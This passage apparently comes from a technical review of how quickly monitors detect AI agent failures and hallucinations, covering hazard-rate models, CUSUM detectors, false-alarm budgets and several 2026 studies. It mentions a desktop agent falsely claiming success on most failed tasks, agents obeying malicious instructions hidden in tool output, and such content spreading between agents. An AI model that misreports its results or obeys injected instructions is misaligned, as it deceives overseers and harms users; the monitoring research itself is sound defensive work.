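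*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) argues that this model roughly fits real agents. The data came from METR, a research organisation that ran agents on 170 software and reasoning tasks and estimated how long each task takes a person. Ord measured the hazard per minute of human working time instead of per step. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, so the model gives it a 25% chance of success on a task of about two hours and an 80% chance on a task of 19 minutes. METR estimated the task length for 80% success at 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

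*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes an alternative that fits the data about as well. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent, rather than as a number of chances to fail. If that is correct, METR's data are little help in working out when errors occur within a task.

By February 2026, Ord had concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard probably isn't constant. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. The curve's shape parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. The parameter was about 0.6 for the agents and about 0.37 for humans, which suggested that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on.

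But Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. If an agent has a constant hazard of 1% per step on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones, and gets equal numbers of each, its average hazard at the first step is 5.5%. After 30 steps, about 95% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks and the average hazard is down to 1.5%, although the hazard on each task hasn't changed. Ord's 2025 essay had raised this possibility in a footnote.

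Repeated runs of the same task help to separate the two explanations because the difficulty stays the same. Zhao analysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard. The strongest models showed signs of a rising hazard, but these were not robust. In the newer of METR's two data releases, nine of ten such models showed a rise in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated.

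This analysis assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of simple arithmetic and found that it failed. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

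These were not agent tasks, but *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found a similar result when it compared ten models as agents. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. With a constant hazard, it would have succeeded on 33% of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on 22.2%.

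*Beyond pass@1* attributes such gaps to agents that persist in a mistake once they have made it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 33% was already calculated as if a run fails when any one part fails. The parts of a longer task must be harder, or mistakes must be harder to recover from. Averaged over all ten models, however, success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, a slower decline than a constant hazard implies.

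No single hazard curve fits all this evidence, but a company that measures errors only on short tests may underestimate how often its agent makes errors early in a long job.

The shape of the hazard has a fairly small effect on the monitor itself. In Shiryaev's method, the hazard sets the odds of a fault before any evidence arrives. The previous section used a constant hazard of 1 in 1,000 per task. If the true hazard is twice as high, the monitor needs about ln 2 = 0.69 nats less evidence to be equally sure of a fault, which is the amount the invoice agent supplies in about eight tasks.

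The errors that follow a first mistake can matter more than the mistake itself. Wang and colleagues review evidence that one mistake makes others more likely. In one study, GPT-4's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks could explain part of that gap. In a more controlled experiment, researchers inserted wrong outputs into a model's history, and its later accuracy fell.

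Wang and colleagues also calculate how much early correction could help. In their hypothetical example, an agent makes an error on 3% of steps, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ruining the run at each later step. Without correction, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If an error also has a 25% chance of being corrected at each later step, about 60% survive.

### Time left after onset

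The time left after onset is the number of steps between an error's onset and the end of the run or irreversible harm. An alarm can help only if it comes within that time. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, measured the steps to the end of the run in 771 failures from AFTraj-2K, a collection of coding, maths and general agent tasks. In 61% of them, the run ended within three steps of onset. Only 53 runs, or 6.9%, had nine or more steps left.

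These figures partly reflect how Zhang, Zhu and colleagues built the collection in *AgentForesight* (2026). They defined onset as the decisive error, the mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Some failures arose naturally, and in these several language models voted on where the decisive error was. The researchers created the rest by inserting a mistake at a sampled step of a successful run.

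Short runs also leave little time after an error, whatever the agent does. With a constant hazard of 1% per step, the chance that an error leaves three steps or fewer is about 2% in a 100-step run, 18% in a 20-step run and 66% in a six-step run. An agent that worked in runs of six or seven steps would produce a figure close to 61% even if errors were equally likely at every step. The AFTraj-2K figures are therefore a poor guide to agents that work for hours, but they may suit many current products better. In a survey of 86 deployed systems that Wang and colleagues cite, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

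Errors in Wang and colleagues' own sample left somewhat more time. In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. The median time from the error to the final wrong output, or to the end of the run, was 5.5 steps. The mean was 17.9 steps because a few errors lasted much longer, including one that lasted 126 steps.

The definition of onset accounts for some of the difference. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest fault, and in 37 of the 88 runs they placed it before the human-labeled decisive error, typically by three steps. Moving onset three steps earlier in AFTraj-2K would at least double the time left in the 61% of runs that have the least time, but it would also add three steps to every monitor's delay.

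Clear signs of failure tend to come later than the fault itself. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, gave three language models the full record of failed conversations and agent runs, and asked them to rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. They counted a turn as highly relevant if its average rating was at least 4. Few turns qualified, and the first usually came in the second half of the run:

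| Type of task | Highly relevant turns | Average position of the first one |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 4.7% | 73% of the way through |
| Appointment booking | 5.4% | 84% |
| Persuading someone to donate | 9.0% | 59% |
| Using apps through code (AppWorld) | 11.3% | 63% |
| Household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld) | 9.5% | 69% |

If faults enter early and clear signs appear late, much of the detection delay passes before a monitor has strong evidence to act on. However, the two studies covered different tasks, and weaker evidence is often available sooner. Wang and colleagues found that evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run ended in 68 of their 95 runs. In 32 of those runs, the evidence was already available when the fault entered. The agents acted on such evidence in only seven runs, so a better monitor could probably shorten some of the delay.

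Agents are also slow to recognise that they are failing. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, on puzzles, information searches, software repairs and simulated warehouse management, then replayed each run to the model that had produced it. At every turn, the model had to estimate how much more of its budget it needed, in tokens, money or other resources, or declare the task impossible. On failed runs, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last 20% of the run.

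BAGEN measures how late the warning comes relative to the end of the run, not how long after onset. Lin and colleagues did not mark when each run became hopeless, so some of the optimistic predictions may have been reasonable at the time.

Even late warnings had some value. Stopping a run at its first "impossible" verdict would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The false-alarm rates were 2.2% to 6.6% per question, and a run contains many questions, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a run was higher.

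### Matching the measure to the pattern

The best measure for a monitor depends on when the harm occurs. Let h(t) be the harm that an agent does t steps after onset if no alarm has stopped it. As before, S(t) is the share of all errors with an alarm by that time. Then:

average harm per error = sum of h(t) × (1 − S(t)) over all steps from onset

In the earlier database example, h(t) was one record at every step. Other patterns have a different h(t), which changes the part of the curve that matters:

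| Pattern | When the harm occurs | Most useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent fault | At a steady rate | Mean delay |
| Short fault, or little time left | Within a few steps | Share of errors with an alarm inside that window |
| Irreversible act | At once | Error rates of a check before the act |
| Drift or cascade | At a growing rate | Delay weighted by harm |
| Same fault in many copies | In all copies together | Mean delay in tasks, pooled across copies |

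For a persistent fault, the sum is proportional to the mean delay if each miss is counted as a delay equal to the time left after onset. This avoids an arbitrary penalty for misses, such as the 28 days in the study of disease outbreaks. Statisticians call the delay of a missed error censored, because it is known only to exceed the time left. Substituting the time left gives the correct harm for that run but understates the monitor's delay.

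When there is little time to catch errors, the monitor with the shorter mean delay can catch fewer of them. Suppose an agent puts a wrong figure in a report and emails the report four steps later. One monitor always raises an alarm six steps after the error, which is too late to stop the email. Another takes three steps for 60% of errors and 40 steps for the rest. Its mean delay is 17.8 steps, but it catches 60% of the errors before the email goes out.

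The probability of an alarm within four steps ranks the two correctly. The same measure suits hallucinated text if the text can return to the facts by itself, which is an assumption in some models. It also suits most of the AFTraj-2K failures. Dubey found that a monitor that accumulates evidence over several steps does much better when more time is left.

An alarm about an irreversible act is useful only if it comes before the act goes through. A person or program therefore has to approve each action in advance, and the important measure is how often that check is wrong. Suppose 20 of 10,000 payments are wrong, and a check catches 90% of the wrong ones and blocks 0.5% of the correct ones. It stops 18 wrong payments and about 50 correct ones. As with the invoice reviewer, misses and wrong blocks need separate figures. Delay matters again if the agent repeats the act, because an alarm after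 the first wrong payment could still prevent the next one.

Some irreversible errors can be prevented without a monitor. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents sent the same change to an outside system twice in 28% of episodes. The rate fell to 4% when every request carried a key that identified duplicates.

In a drift or a cascade, long delays do disproportionate harm. If the harm per step starts at zero and grows by one unit each step, a monitor that is always 10 steps late allows 45 units of harm. A monitor that alarms immediately half the time and 20 steps late the other half has the same mean delay but allows 95 units on average. Errors can spread quickly between agents. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, malicious content in shared files reached 60–80% of agents over up to eight handoffs.

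Drift has no obvious onset, so evaluators have to decide how far an agent may stray before it counts as wrong. For the agent that cuts cloud costs, onset might be the first time it shuts down a server that someone has used in the past week. A definition that tolerated more drift would put the onset later and make every monitor's delay look shorter.

When many copies of an agent share a fault, pooling their results can shorten the delay. At a threshold of 6.9, CUSUM needs 78 tasks on average to detect the change. If 100 copies of the invoice agent each file one invoice an hour, a monitor that pools their results reaches that number in 47 minutes, whereas a separate monitor for each copy would take 78 hours on average. The firm would get false alarms at the same overall rate either way.

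But if people then take 45 minutes to respond, the copies will file another 75 invoices. A fault in a single copy is also hard to detect from pooled results. If one of the 100 copies starts to fail 10% of its tasks, the combined failure rate rises only from 2% to 2.08%.

### Stakes and reversibility

Partnership on AI argues that the need for real-time detection depends on the stakes, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and what the agent's design allows it to do. Its examples of high stakes include handling sensitive data and changing critical code. It classes payments, deletions and messages as irreversible, and work in an isolated test environment as reversible. An agent with lasting memory and a free choice of tools needs more monitoring, because its errors can spread in less obvious ways.

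No measurements support this argument about priorities, but the cost of monitoring makes it persuasive. Partnership on AI notes that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. A company that uses an agent to draft web pages in a test environment could reasonably check only the finished pages and track mainly the error rate of that check. It would have good reason to pay for live monitoring of an agent that can change its production systems.

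Partnership on AI recommends controls before each action, during execution and across several steps, because no single control catches everything. For example, only the check before the action could stop an agent from deleting a customer's only backup.

People can reverse many actions only for a limited time. A bank may be able to recall a transfer until it settles, and a cloud provider may keep deleted files for 30 days. The useful measure is the share of errors that someone detects and reverses before the deadline, so the window has to cover both the detection delay and the response delay. If a transfer settles after an hour and staff need 45 minutes to act on an alert, the monitor has 15 minutes to raise it.

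## Hallucinations in streamed text: measured delay against the theoretical minimum

A hallucination is a passage that a language model makes up. When a chatbot displays an answer as the model writes it, people may read a hallucination within seconds, so a monitor has only a few words in which to react. Igor Itkin's *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (June 2026) treats the start of a hallucination as a change to detect, and compares the delay of working detectors with the theoretical minimum. Itkin looks for a change within a single answer, whereas Xie had proposed alarms for changes across many interactions.

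### Answers that switch between two states

For *RAGTruth* (2024), Niu, Wu and colleagues gave six language models from 2023 source material and asked them to answer questions, describe restaurants and bars, or summarise news. Annotators then marked as a hallucination every passage that contradicted the source or went beyond it, even if it was true. The test set has 2,700 answers, and 943 contain at least one hallucination. The answers average about 126 tokens, which are in effect whole words because Itkin's system scores text word by word.

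*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) lists all 33 numbers that the detectors use for each token. Twenty describe the text, including whether the word appears in the source and how many recent words did not. Seven come from a model that estimates whether the source supports or contradicts the sentence. The other six mostly measure how improbable the word is under a small language model, TinyLlama.

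In Itkin's model of the text, each token is either faithful or hallucinated, and its state depends only on the state of the token before it (a first-order Markov chain). The probability that a token is hallucinated is 0.004 after a faithful token and 0.907 after a hallucinated one. The average hallucination therefore lasts 1 ÷ (1 − 0.907) ≈ 11 tokens. Letting the state depend on the previous two, three or four tokens barely improved the fit.

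The model is less accurate about how long individual hallucinations last. It implies that 39% of them end within five tokens, but Itkin counted 51% in the full collection.

### A minimum of about 1.3 tokens

The minimum comes from the same formula as in the invoice example, the logarithm of the ARL divided by the information rate. To estimate the rate, Itkin fitted a bell curve to each of the 33 features, once for faithful tokens and once for hallucinated ones, and measured how far the two sets of curves differ. The result was about 3.5 nats per token. At an ARL of 100 tokens:

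minimum delay ≈ ln(100) ÷ 3.5 = 4.6 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens

Bell curves poorly describe yes-or-no features such as "is this word a number?". A CUSUM that used these fitted curves took about 41 tokens to raise an alarm, longer than any other detector in the study. Itkin also tried an estimate that assumes no particular curve, which gave 2.8 nats and a minimum delay of 1.6 tokens, so the choice of curve doesn't seem to affect the result much.

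The figure isn't a strict minimum at such a low ARL. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, points out that Lorden's result holds only as the ARL grows without limit. The formula overstated the delay in the invoice example, and it does so slightly in Itkin's study too. A monitor that could see the annotators' labels would raise its alarm on the first hallucinated token, with no delay, but the formula gives a minimum of 1.0 token. An error of a token or so matters little here, because the real detectors were much slower.

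### Faster alarms, fewer catches

Itkin set every detector's threshold to give an ARL of about 100 tokens on hallucination-free answers. The linear detector adds up the 33 features with fixed weights. The nonlinear one uses decision trees, which can respond to combinations of features. Both score one token at a time. The recurrent detector is a neural network that processes the answer from the start and carries forward information from earlier tokens.

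| Detector | Mean delay when it catches an onset | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent, alarm on a single high score | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent, scores added up by CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The recurrent CUSUM looks 2.7 times as fast as the linear detector, but it catches the fewest onsets in the table. Its low recall may make its average delay misleadingly short, as with the monitor in the database example that recognised only crude errors. Out of 100 onsets, the nonlinear detector catches 40 and the recurrent CUSUM 24. If the nonlinear detector's delays are exponentially distributed, its fastest 24 catches take only about 7 tokens on average. The nonlinear detector could therefore be better at every delay, even though its average is worse.

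Itkin also reports a delay that includes misses, counting each miss as the length of the text left after onset. By this measure, the detectors take 56 to 66 tokens, about half the length of an average answer.

Even a successful alarm often comes after the hallucination has ended. Under the two-state model, only about a third of hallucinations are still going 11 tokens after onset. The study counts an alarm at any later point in the answer as a catch. A late alarm could still prompt a correction, but the reader has already received the false statement.

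### One per cent of tokens or one per cent of answers

An ARL of 100 tokens allows a false alarm on about 1% of tokens. If these fall evenly across the text, the chance of at least one in a clean answer of 120 tokens is:

1 − 0.99^120 ≈ 70%

A chatbot that stopped at every alarm would cut off seven out of ten sound answers. The proportion would be lower if the false alarms clustered in a few answers, but probably still far too high for a product.

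*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists a minimum ARL and a limit on the chance of a false alarm by a fixed time as separate criteria. For a chatbot, the fixed time is the end of an answer. Itkin chose the ARL so that the measured delays would be in the same units as the theoretical minimum. This is reasonable for a test of the theory, but chatbot users will notice how many answers the detector interrupts.

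To interrupt only 1% of clean answers, the monitor would need an ARL of about 12,000 tokens. The theoretical minimum delay would then only double, to 2.7 tokens, because it depends on the logarithm of the ARL. The recurrent CUSUM's delay would increase more. Its scores provide far less evidence per token than the formula assumes, and even after accounting for this, its delay at an ARL of 100 was about twice the predicted value. If its delay were also twice the predicted value at an ARL of 12,000, detection would take about 24 tokens, and nine in ten hallucinations would have ended by then. Itkin didn't test a false-alarm limit this strict.

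The loose budget also helps explain the low recall. An alarm before onset counts as a miss in this study, even if the detector would have flagged the hallucination later. If onset comes after 60 faithful tokens, an ARL of 100 gives a 45% chance of a false alarm before it. This is probably why the recall of the recurrent CUSUM rises as the budget gets stricter, from 19% at an ARL of 50 to 32% at an ARL of 200. Many misses may come from a false-alarm rate that is too high, although Itkin attributes the low recall to the difficulty of detection at a low rate.

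Some of the catches are probably luck as well. In an answer with 60 tokens before onset and 75 from onset to the end, a monitor that raised an alarm at random on 1% of tokens would have a 29% chance of catching the hallucination, with an average delay of 32 tokens. The linear detector's figures are almost the same, at 31% and 30.8 tokens. The recurrent CUSUM is clearly faster than the random monitor but doesn't catch more hallucinations. These lengths are only a rough guess at a typical answer, and the study didn't test a random monitor, which would have been a useful comparison.

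### Why the detectors are slower than the minimum

The recurrent CUSUM takes about nine times the theoretical minimum delay to detect a hallucination. Itkin attributes a factor of 4.5 to the CUSUM's scores carrying less evidence than the features, and a factor of about 2 to the theoretical formula being inaccurate over such short delays.

To measure the evidence in a score, Itkin treats it as a bet, much like the gamblers' bets on the invoice agent. Let Y be the amount that one token adds to the running total before the floor at zero applies. A gambler's money is multiplied by e^(ωY) at each token, where ω sets how boldly the gambler bets. Itkin picks the ω that makes the game fair on faithful text, so that the multiplier averages exactly 1. The score's information rate is then the average growth in the logarithm of the gambler's money on hallucinated text:

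information rate = ω × (average of Y on hallucinated tokens)

For the recurrent detector, this rate is 0.95 × 0.82 = 0.78 nats per token, compared with an estimated 3.5 nats for the features. Itkin proves that no score can have a higher rate than the features, and that a score can match their rate only if it is the log-likelihood ratio, apart from a change of scale or an added constant. At 0.78 nats per token, the formula predicts a delay of 4.6 ÷ 0.78 = 5.9 tokens.

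Rescaling the scores does not change the information rate, because if every Y doubles, ω halves. More flexible adjustments, which stretch some parts of the scale more than others, raised the rate only to 0.87 nats.

Itkin also tried to add evidence by having the language model answer each question five more times and using a program to check how far the new answers contradicted the original. By one estimate this added 0.83 nats per token, but the delay with misses included did not improve, going from 51.3 tokens to 52.6. These delays were measured on answers from a single model.

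Itkin concludes that the detector needs better features rather than a larger network. The 33 features differ between faithful and hallucinated text mostly in how widely they vary. Differences in their average values account for only 0.40 nats. A CUSUM designed to use the differences in variation had a recall 6.5 percentage points higher than the best token-by-token detector, though Itkin reports this gain only for text from open models.

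The estimate of 3.5 nats may also be too high. If the scores of faithful and hallucinated tokens followed bell curves of equal width, that rate would correspond to an AUC of about 0.97, whereas the recurrent detector's AUC is about 0.80. The evidence might be concentrated in a few very revealing tokens, which would allow a high rate with a lower AUC. But until some detector comes close to a delay of 1.3 tokens at the same ARL, the theoretical minimum may reflect Itkin's estimation method as much as the limits of detection.

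Detectors that read the language model's internal activations might find more evidence. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports a delay of 1.2 tokens for such a detector, slightly under Itkin's minimum. But the paper gives no ARL for that figure, and a detector can become faster by raising more false alarms. Itkin found activations less useful than the 33 features. On text from two open models, detectors that used activations had AUCs of 0.54 to 0.64, while the recurrent network with the 33 features reached 0.77 and 0.83.

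### Better scores or accumulated evidence

To see how much it helped to add up evidence with CUSUM, Itkin broke down the improvement from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens:

| Change to the detector | Delay removed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear instead of linear scores | 12.9 tokens | 8.8 to 17.0 |
| CUSUM added to the nonlinear scores | 4.5 tokens | 1.8 to 7.1 |
| Recurrent network instead of decision trees | 1.9 tokens | −1.0 to 4.7 |

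About two-thirds of the improvement came from better scores for individual tokens and a quarter from adding those scores up. The benefit of the recurrent network was too small to distinguish from chance. All three figures cover only the onsets that each detector caught, so differences in recall could explain some of the apparent gain.

This weakens the claim that accuracy measures miss the point. If better scores for individual tokens do most of the work, a measure of how well a detector scores individual tokens should predict much of its speed. With equal-width bell curves, the information rate is z², where z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share of the area equal to the AUC below it. An AUC of 0.80, for example, gives a z of about 0.85. This simple rule comes remarkably close to the rates that Itkin measured:

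| Detector | AUC | Rate calculated from AUC | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.730 | 0.38 nats | 0.35 nats |
| Recurrent | 0.802 | 0.72 nats | 0.78 nats |
| Recurrent, reading in both directions | 0.840 | 0.99 nats | 1.00 nats |

The last detector needs the finished text, so it could not monitor a live stream. With CUSUM, the recurrent detector was 2.7 times as fast as the linear one, compared with the factor of about 1.9 expected from the AUCs alone.

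AUC still doesn't capture some differences in performance. Adding CUSUM to the nonlinear detector cut its delay from 17.9 to 13.4 tokens without changing its scores for individual tokens. In Itkin's companion paper, a network that processes short stretches of text was better at finding onsets to within three tokens than the two-way recurrent network, although its AUC was lower. The detector with an AUC of 0.80 would miss most onsets and interrupt most clean answers, which its AUC doesn't show. AUC ranked these detectors fairly well, but delay and recall at a realistic false-alarm rate are much more informative for deciding whether to use one.

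### Weak points in the test

The formula treats each token as independent evidence, but neighbouring tokens have similar scores, with a correlation of 0.94 between one score and the next on clean text. The formula predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens without the standard correction for this dependence and about 126 with it, which is more than ten times the actual figure. Neither would have been a good forecast. Itkin explains that the correction applies to long delays, whereas these alarms come before the scores have had time to vary much.

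The evidence may also fade after onset. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured how uncertain four of the RAGTruth models were about each token. This uncertainty separated the first token of a hallucination from faithful text with an AUC close to 0.8, but later tokens with an AUC only slightly above 0.5. A monitor that relied on this uncertainty would gain very little by waiting. Some of Itkin's other features, such as the check for contradictions, cover a whole sentence and may stay useful for longer.

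CUSUM theory also assumes that a change lasts. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* explains that in practice this means much longer than the average detection delay. Here the change and the average delay each last about 11 tokens. Itkin considers only the first hallucination in each answer. Tajer and Heydari's window measure seems a better fit, since their theory allows for several short changes in one stream.

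Some of the features would not be available in a live stream. The contradiction check uses the complete sentence, and the word's relative position depends on the length of the whole answer. These features give the detectors information about text that the model would not yet have written, so the measured delays are probably shorter than they would be in live use. Itkin did not test how much difference this makes.

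The labels are another source of error. Niu and colleagues' annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers but only 78.8% of marked passages. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the test set, using a language model to pick out doubtful cases for two people to review. They found hallucinations in 676 answers originally labelled clean, over a third of all answers with that label. In one case, the source reported that an illness had affected 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the answer said "100 passengers and 5 crew".

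If the new labels are right, some of the alarms counted as false in Itkin's study were correct. The thresholds would then be stricter than intended, and the detectors may be better than they appear. New labels could also move an onset earlier, which would lengthen the delay of any alarm that came after it.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) shows how much the choice of onset label can affect results. In a test on answers that fell into repetitive loops, an automated judge marked 10 of 139 onsets at least 380 tokens later than a human reviewer did. Alarms raised after a loop had begun could therefore count as early warnings. When the reviewer's labels were used instead, the share of loops with an early warning fell by up to 12 percentage points.

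### From words to actions

The figures of 1.3 and 11.5 tokens apply to one collection of text from 2023 models and don't convert into steps of an agent's work. An evaluator can still apply the method to agents by setting a false-alarm budget per run, converting it to a rate per step, and calculating how much evidence each step must supply.

Suppose an agent works in runs of ten steps, and its owner accepts a false alarm in 1% of healthy runs. The monitor then needs an ARL of about 1,000 steps, which takes 6.9 nats of evidence. To raise an alarm within three steps of an error, it needs about 2.3 nats per step. By the bell-curve rule, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.94 for individual steps. Itkin's recurrent detector has a much lower AUC of 0.80 for individual words. The formula tends to overstate delays, so an AUC somewhat below 0.94 might be enough.

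Agents may make this easier in two ways. Their faults often persist for the rest of the run, as CUSUM assumes, while hallucinations in these answers usually end within a line or two. A single agent step can also provide much more evidence than a single word. Dubey points out that every figure a tool-using agent reports should match a result from one of its tools, and a simple program can check for that match.

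A monitor can also check text before release, as with the payments in the previous section. A chatbot could hold back each sentence until the monitor approves it, which would make the reader wait briefly. Itkin's contradiction check needs the full sentence anyway. If sentences were held back, the monitor's error rates would matter more than its delay.

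## A low-cost monitor on tool-using agents

Dubey's August 2026 study runs CUSUM alongside agents while they call tools. The monitor takes a few measurements of each step and checks whether the run still resembles healthy ones. Unlike a language-model judge, it doesn't interpret the agent's work. Checking a step takes about 200 microseconds, roughly a thousandth of the time a judge needs.

### How the monitor works

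At each step, the monitor records the type of action, the length of the output, whether a tool returned an error, and a numerical summary of the text's meaning. It can also record how uncertain the model was about its own words, but this measurement added almost nothing, so little is lost if a provider withholds it.

Several echo state networks then predict the next step's measurements from the steps so far. An echo state network is a small neural network with fixed, random internal connections, so training adjusts only its output layer. Signals from earlier steps circulate in the network for a while, which gives it a short memory. Dubey trains the networks only on healthy runs, so the monitor needs no examples of failure.

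The difference between the prediction and the agent's actual step is the surprise. It takes the place of the likelihood ratios in the invoice example, which require a known failure rate for the broken agent. Each kind of measurement, or channel, has its own running total. The usual form of such a total is:

total_t = max(0, total_{t−1} + surprise_t − k)

Here k is an allowance for the surprise that is normal in a healthy run. Keeping a separate total for each channel prevents a clear signal in one, such as repeated tool errors, from being masked by normal readings in the others.

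The threshold also comes from healthy runs. Dubey scores a set of them and puts the threshold where about 5% would raise an alarm. A small set can't fix that rate with much certainty, as Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, explains. If the threshold is the highest score among m independent healthy runs, one can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no higher than:

1 − 0.05^(1/m)

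Certifying a rate below 5% this way takes 59 healthy runs. Dubey's minimum of 15 is enough to certify only a rate below about 18%.

### What the monitor catches

Dubey collected 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, using three agent frameworks. Most runs came from small open models that run on a local computer (Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 3 to 8 billion parameters), and the rest came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these models are much weaker than the leading agents of late 2026. The tasks used mock tools or simple research loops.

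Dubey injected the fault in most of the failed runs, so the exact onset is known in those runs. But an injected fault may be easier or harder to notice than a natural one.

The study's main result is a recall of 71% with false alarms capped at 5%, and an AUC of 0.872. The abstract attributes these figures to the 2,823 runs, but the body of the paper reports the same figures for a simulator that generates the monitor's measurements directly, without a language model. Dubey states there that no claim about deployment is based on it. The 71% is therefore poor evidence about real agents. Across eight datasets that include real agents, the monitor's AUC averaged 0.802, compared with 0.807 for a simpler detector that measures how far each step is from healthy ones.

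Recall on injected failures varied enormously with the type of fault:

| Injected fault | Recall |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48% to 100% |
| The agent abruptly changes its goal | 66% to 86% on four of five datasets |
| A search returns the wrong documents | 0% to 20% |

The monitor can detect a loop because it measures the agent's behaviour, which a loop changes. It misses an agent working from the wrong documents, because that agent behaves as usual and writes a normal-looking answer. It also misses slow drift, because each step differs only slightly from the one before. It cannot detect a number that is wrong but plausible.

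Dubey tried to close this gap with nine measurements of content, such as whether a retrieved document was relevant to the question. When the old and new measurements shared one false-alarm budget, recall on content faults rose from 27% to 45%, and recall on behavioural faults hardly changed (74% to 73%).

A language-model judge misses different kinds of failure. Dubey had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge a sample of the collected runs, and it detected all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases of corrupted content. Its overall recall was 55%, and its false-alarm rate was about 5%. Dubey's simulations had assumed 90% recall. With the measured rates, a scheme that called the judge only when the monitor flagged a possible problem kept 43% of the detections that judging every step would have made, down from 82% under the original assumptions. It still needed only 6% of the calls.

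### When few steps remain

A monitor that adds up evidence needs time to do so. Dubey compared such a monitor with a memoryless detector, which judges each step separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, the monitor's advantage was 0.09 when three or fewer steps remained after onset and 0.40 when nine or more remained.

Suppose the threshold is 6 and each step after onset adds 1.5 to the total. The monitor raises an alarm at the fourth step. If the run ends after the third step, the total is only 4.5 and the monitor raises no alarm.

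In AFTraj-2K, 61% of errors are followed by three steps or fewer. Dubey applied the monitor to this collection without retraining the monitor. The AUC was 0.745, but with false alarms limited to 5%, the monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures, no better than raising an alarm at random on 5% of runs.

The failures in AFTraj-2K can be detected. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on other runs from the collection, and it raised alarms on 125 of 163 failed test runs and false alarms on 2.4% of healthy ones. It had the advantages of training on similar failures and access to the agents' text.

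A CUSUM does better on long failures. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a much stronger agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent scored 82.9 on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks on which people score 72.4. It failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success on 64 of those failures, so its own reports were of little use for detecting them.

The CUSUM caught 42.3% of the failures, with false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs. The median alarm came 31 steps before the end of the run. Kumar and colleagues didn't mark when each error began, so this figure doesn't give the detection delay. The monitor caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time. It caught none on media-player and document tasks, where failures typically ended quickly, with the agent confidently claiming success.

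### Why a fair AUC can go with almost no catches

An AUC of 0.745 means that a random failed run scores higher than a random healthy run about three times out of four. But to trigger an alarm, a failed run has to score higher than about 95% of healthy runs.

In the example with a threshold of 6, suppose a typical healthy run peaks at 2. The failed run that stopped at 4.5 ranks above it, which raises the AUC, but it doesn't trigger an alarm. On a collection full of short failures, the monitor could easily have a respectable AUC and catch almost none of them.

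The gap can be even wider. If six of 100 healthy runs score higher than every failed run and the other 94 score lower, the AUC is 0.94. But if at most five false alarms are allowed, the threshold must be above the score of at least one of those six runs. That puts it above every failed run too, so the monitor catches none of them.

If the scores of healthy and failed runs followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.745 would correspond to a recall of about 24% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The monitor's recall was only 4.8%. AUC predicted the speed of Itkin's detectors fairly well because their scores roughly fitted that pattern, but it would have been badly misleading for this monitor.

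Gao found a more extreme case with a monitor that reads a model's internal activations to predict whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The monitor had an AUC of 0.922, yet at a 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. One reason is that Gao calculated the AUC over single attempts but set the budget over groups of ten attempts at the same task. If the attempts were independent, a 5% budget per group would allow a false-alarm rate of only about 0.5% per attempt.

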